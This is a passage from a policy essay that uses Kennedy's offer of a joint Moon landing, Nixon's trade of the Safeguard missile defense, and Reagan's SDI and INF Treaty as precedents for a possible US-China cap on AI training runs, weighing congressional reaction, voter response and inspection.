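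## Earlier presidents who sought limits or cooperation in a race

John F. Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan each committed the United States to expensive projects in its contest with the Soviet Union, then proposed cooperation or accepted limits while the contest continued. Their actions were closer to signing a cap on AI training than the chip sales were, which loosened one part of the race policy.

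### Kennedy's offer to share the Moon

On May 25, 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing an American on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had become the first human in space six weeks earlier, and Kennedy felt great pressure to overtake the Soviet Union, according to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*. But in a Gallup poll that spring, only about a third of Americans were willing to spend an estimated $40 billion on a Moon landing.

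Kennedy was more flexible in private. Within two weeks of the speech, he twice suggested cooperation to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their meeting in Vienna. Americans did not learn of this until September 1963, as The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* recounts. In July 1963 he was still publicly committed to the race. When reporters asked whether the United States would continue if the Soviets dropped out, he said yes, because a Moon flight would demonstrate "the capacity to dominate space". Trump's 2025 order on AI uses very similar language.

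Two months later, on September 20, Kennedy told the United Nations General Assembly that the two countries should consider a joint expedition to the Moon. He asked why the first flight should be "a matter of national competition".

Kennedy's aides had often discussed whether to compete or cooperate with the Soviet Union in space, but the offer to cooperate was a late idea. Arthur Schlesinger, who was drafting the speech, wanted a dramatic proposal to Moscow and added this one without much forethought. According to Apollo Explorer's copy of *The Partnership*, NASA's history of its later joint flight with the Soviets, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote to Kennedy that cooperation would ease the pressure to meet the 1970 deadline. Bundy added that the administration could easily argue that its own crash effort had made the Soviets ready to cooperate. A president who signed a training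 cap could make the same argument about China. Kennedy also asked James Webb, the head of NASA, whether he could stop his agency from undercutting the offer, and Webb ordered NASA's centers not to comment.

Webb was worried because nobody had prepared Congress for the offer. Soviet delegates at the UN seemed delighted, according to *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963), but the Soviet government made no official comment, and its newspapers mostly ignored the offer. Kennedy therefore had to defend the proposal at home even though the Soviet Union had not accepted it.

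The harshest criticism came from people who had supported the Moon program. Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on manned space flight, wrote to ask whether Kennedy was abandoning the goal. The White House sent him a copy of a letter in which Kennedy had told another congressman that the space effort and the offer to cooperate were parts of a single policy. Teague told his staff that he would as soon cooperate with a Texas rattlesnake. Aviation Week's *From The Archives* recalls that the editor of a leading aerospace magazine called the offer an "extraordinary feat of political contortion" and warned that it could lead to drastic cuts.

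On October 10, the House debated a bill that funded NASA and 25 other agencies. Thomas Pelly, a Washington Republican, proposed an amendment barring NASA from spending any of the money on a Moon landing with a communist country. The Chicago Tribune (1963) reported that it carried 99 to 93 in a standing vote and 125 to 110 when members walked past tellers to be counted. NASA's *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1963* (2023) describes a less strict amendment, which required Senate approval for any such agreement. The House then passed the whole bill 302 to 32. Most members still wanted to race, since they also voted down further cuts to the space program that day.

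By December, Congress had rewritten the provision. *Public Law 88-215* (1963) barred NASA from using its funds for "a manned lunar landing to be carried out jointly" with any other country "without consent of the Congress". The final wording covered allies as well as communist countries but let Congress approve a joint landing later. Unlike the 2018 amendment to punish ZTE, the provision survived negotiations between the House and Senate.

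Lyndon Johnson, who had become president in November after Kennedy's assassination, signed the bill containing the restriction on December 19. Johnson (1963), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act*, called the restriction "undesirable in principle" but thought it would have no practical effect, since there was no chance of a joint landing in that fiscal year. Vetoing the bill would have meant rejecting the budgets of 26 agencies. Congress kept the restriction in NASA's spending bills through fiscal 1966.

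The episode shows that Congress can use a spending bill to take control of cooperation with a rival, even by a margin of only 15 votes, but it does not show that the restriction stopped a joint flight. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father was generally receptive to the offer. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) reports that some historians think Khrushchev saw it as a ploy to open up Soviet society and expose Soviet technology. The Soviet missile forces strongly opposed it, and Khrushchev had no personal relationship with Johnson. Kennedy had not given up after the House vote. On November 12, ten days before his death, he sent Webb a directive on space cooperation with the Soviets.

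Voters hardly seem to have reacted. Gallup measured Kennedy's approval in the high 50s both shortly before the speech and in November, when civil rights was a much larger issue.

The Moon program did lose money, though the speech explains only part of the loss. Kennedy had asked for $5.7 billion. In August, before the speech, Congress set a ceiling of $5.35 billion, and NASA eventually got $5.1 billion. The speech therefore accounts for at most $250 million of the $600 million cut. Rumors that the Soviets had left the race also encouraged members of Congress to cut. The House subcommittee responsible for NASA's money came within one vote of reducing it to $4.2 billion. Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, observed in early 1964 that talk of cooperation may have weakened Kennedy's case for the budget.

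After Kennedy's death, the Apollo program became a memorial to him. In June 1964 the Senate rejected a 10 percent cut to Apollo by 42 to 38, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 414* (1964). A year later the House voted 389 to 11 to support the space program. Americans landed on the Moon in 1969.

For much of this time, the Soviets were hardly racing to put a person on the Moon. They did not approve their own crewed landing program until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's pledge. Frye had considered whether the Soviets would use joint talks to delay the Americans while pushing ahead themselves, as many people now fear China would. He doubted it because he saw no sign of a substantial Soviet effort.

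### Nixon's missile defense

When Nixon took office in January 1969, a missile defense program was already under way. Johnson's administration had planned a system called Sentinel to protect cities from a small Chinese attack, and residents near Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. On March 14, Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly protect American missile silos in thinly populated states such as North Dakota and Montana. He promised to review the program every year in light of technical progress, the Soviet threat and any talks on limiting arms. This was a cautious commitment, because the public knew in advance what might change his mind.

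The Senate almost stopped Safeguard that August. An amendment to block it, from the Maine Republican Margaret Chase Smith, failed on a 50 to 50 tie. Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, although the tie was enough to defeat it. Another amendment, which would have allowed research but not deployment, failed 51 to 49. Most Americans had no opinion about the system, according to Gallup polls that year, so senators were largely free to decide for themselves.

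Talks with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear arms began in November 1969. In 1970, when senators tried again to stop Safeguard's expansion, the administration argued that stopping it would give away a bargaining chip. Some senators who doubted that Safeguard would work could therefore still vote for it. The attempt to stop the expansion failed by 52 to 47.

Nixon traded away most of the planned American missile defense system in Moscow on May 26, 1972. He and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to limit each country to two missile defense sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and they lowered the limit to one site in 1974. The United States gave up the option of defending the whole country against missiles. The two leaders also froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years, at levels that left the Soviet Union with more than the United States.

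Hawks objected more to the limits on offensive missiles than to those on Safeguard. At the urging of Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington, the Senate voted 56 to 35 to ask future presidents to reject any agreement that set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that he could support the agreements only if it also paid for new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Nixon thus had to offer hawks something in return, much as Elizabeth Saunders's research on elites would suggest.

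The conservative revolt against Nixon in his party was small. John Ashbrook, a Republican congressman from Ohio, ran against him in the 1972 primaries, partly over his dealings with communist governments. Ashbrook won about 10 percent of the vote in New Hampshire, and about the same in California in June, less than two weeks after the Moscow agreements. Gallup put Nixon's approval at around 60 percent after the summit, several points higher than earlier that spring. In November he carried 49 states. He had also visited China, was withdrawing troops from Vietnam and faced a weak opponent, so the victory doesn't measure what voters thought of missile defense.

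The Army abandoned Safeguard's unfinished site in Montana and completed the one in North Dakota. The North Dakota site became fully operational on October 1, 1975, and the House voted the next day to shut it down. Officials had closed most of it by early 1976, after spending nearly $6 billion on the program.

Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he could not have negotiated the 1972 agreements if he had lost the Safeguard vote in 1969. The later talks support his claim, because Soviet negotiators came to want limits on missile defense more than limits on offensive missiles. But the historian James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2018) that opposition in Congress pushed Nixon toward limits he did not much like. By 1970, senators were refusing to pay for the parts of Safeguard meant to protect the wider country, so Nixon may have traded away a system he was already losing in Congress.

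Both accounts can be true. A president can ask Congress to support a program partly for its value in negotiations, as long as the rival wants it stopped and the president is willing to give it up. By this standard, a limit on American training runs might be more useful in negotiations than the H200, if Chinese leaders fear the models those runs would produce.

### Reagan's shield and the conservative revolt

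In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", researched ways to shoot down missiles, partly with weapons in space.

Around seven in ten Americans told pollsters at the time that they favored a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, and in May the House passed a resolution for one by 278 to 149. Reagan opposed the freeze and carried 49 states the following year. His win suggests that the support for slowing AI in current polls may not turn into votes, although Reagan also said that he wanted to reduce nuclear weapons and had a strong economy to run on.

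In 1981, Reagan proposed that the United States would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviets removed the ones they had aimed at Western Europe. Many experts assumed that Moscow would never accept. It had not accepted by late 1983, and American missiles began to arrive in Europe.

Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Just before the meeting, House Democrats dropped several arms control measures from a spending bill to avoid weakening his position. The two leaders discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles and even all nuclear weapons. Reagan offered to share SDI, his planned missile defense, with the Soviet Union once it was finished, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

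Walking away from the summit did not hurt Reagan with voters. Gallup measured his approval at 63 percent later that month. It fell to 47 percent by early December, after Americans learned that his administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and sent some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua.

In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on SDI as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. On December 8, he and Reagan agreed in Washington to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than 1,800 missiles, and the United States fewer than 900.

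Many conservatives were furious. Howard Phillips, head of the Conservative Caucus, called Reagan a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda, and activists ran newspaper advertisements comparing him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who had appeased Hitler. The columnist George Will accused him of moral disarmament. Several Republican senators, including Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming and Jesse Helms of North Carolina, attacked the agreement. Reagan made the quarrel worse shortly before the signing by suggesting that some of his critics had, deep down, accepted that war was inevitable.

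The revolt reached the 1988 presidential campaign. Of the six main Republican candidates, only Vice President George H. W. Bush supported the agreement from the start. Bob Dole waited until after the signing to support it, and the other four opposed it. Bush won the nomination and the presidency, and none of the four opponents came close to the nomination. Republicans chose him for many reasons, and as vice president he could hardly have opposed the agreement, but defending it did not stop him from winning. His campaign is the closest precedent for a successor such as Vance or Rubio who would have to defend Trump's agreement with Xi in a primary.

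Reagan's approval rating barely changed after he signed the INF Treaty. Gallup found that about half of Americans approved of him around the time of the signing and again in January 1988, and large majorities supported the treaty. He left office with 63 percent approval. Conservative leaders attacked the treaty angrily in newspapers but persuaded few ordinary Republicans that Reagan had gone soft on communism.

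SDI continued after the agreement, though Congress never gave Reagan as much money for it as he wanted, and in 1987 Congress barred certain tests of space weapons. The program never produced the shield he had promised. The Clinton administration ended the program's focus on space in 1993, after the government had spent roughly $30 billion.

Reagan shows that a president can accept some limits while keeping the program supporters care about most. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the 1987 agreement carried out his own 1981 proposal. He could tell voters that persistence had worked, and audience cost research suggests they have little reason to punish a leader who gets what he asked for. A president who signed a low training cap would be limiting the core of the race. Reagan is a much better precedent for an agreement on testing or military use, since the president could still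 point to growing American laboratories and data centers.

### Public programs and private laboratories

The largest difference from AI is that the government owned and paid for Apollo, Safeguard and SDI, while private companies own and pay for most American AI development. A president could shrink the government programs, and Congress could attach conditions to their money. A clause like the one from 1963, which could stop NASA from sharing a rocket, would not prevent Anthropic or OpenAI from accepting a common limit with Chinese companies. Congress could still use such a clause to deny money for American inspectors or joint testing.

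Limits on AI are also harder to impose because private companies own the systems. Nixon could stop work in Montana by ordering the Army to stop, but a president cannot end a company's training run that way.

Private interests affected the earlier programs. In October 1963, the Washington Daily News opposed slowing the Moon program because NASA had already placed almost $5 billion in contracts and factories had their tools ready. It cited Webb's estimate that a three-year delay would add $3 billion in overhead. AI investors would make similar arguments about data centers. But a contractor on Apollo or Safeguard had one main customer, the government, which could offer it other work. An AI laboratory has its own customers and shareholders, and no federal agency could easily replace the sales it would lose.

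Some of the equipment would have stayed useful in either case. Wernher von Braun, the engineer in charge of NASA's large rockets, told Congress that only the lunar landing craft was mainly for the Moon landing, and that everything else would give the country a general ability to send people into space. Data centers could similarly keep running existing models if training were capped.

A cap would be simpler than a joint Moon flight in one respect, because each country would keep its own machines and accept the same limit, and the two would not have to build anything together. In September 1963, Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's center for manned space flight, said he trembled at the thought of combining American and Soviet equipment.

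Checking that ceiling would be harder than checking the 1972 limits. American satellites could see the large radars that a missile defense needed, but a training run looks much like any other work inside a data center. The 1987 agreement offers a better model. It allowed up to 30 Soviet inspectors to live in Utah and watch the gates of a factory where a private company, Hercules, had made rocket motors for one of the banned missiles. American inspectors did the same at a factory in Votkinsk, east of Moscow. The inspections lasted until 2001. Hercules was a defense contractor used to government rules, and the inspectors checked for missiles without reading its research. Inspectors of an AI laboratory would probably need to see more. Still, Reagan persuaded Americans to accept Soviet inspectors at a company's gates during the Cold War, so allowing Chinese inspectors in Texas may be more politically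 feasible than it seems.

The Moon race also had a clear finish line. American and Soviet crews flew a joint mission in 1975, after diplomatic relations had improved and the United States had "won" the race with six landings, as NASA puts it. A president who waits for a similar moment in AI may never get one, because the United States and China have not agreed on what winning would mean.
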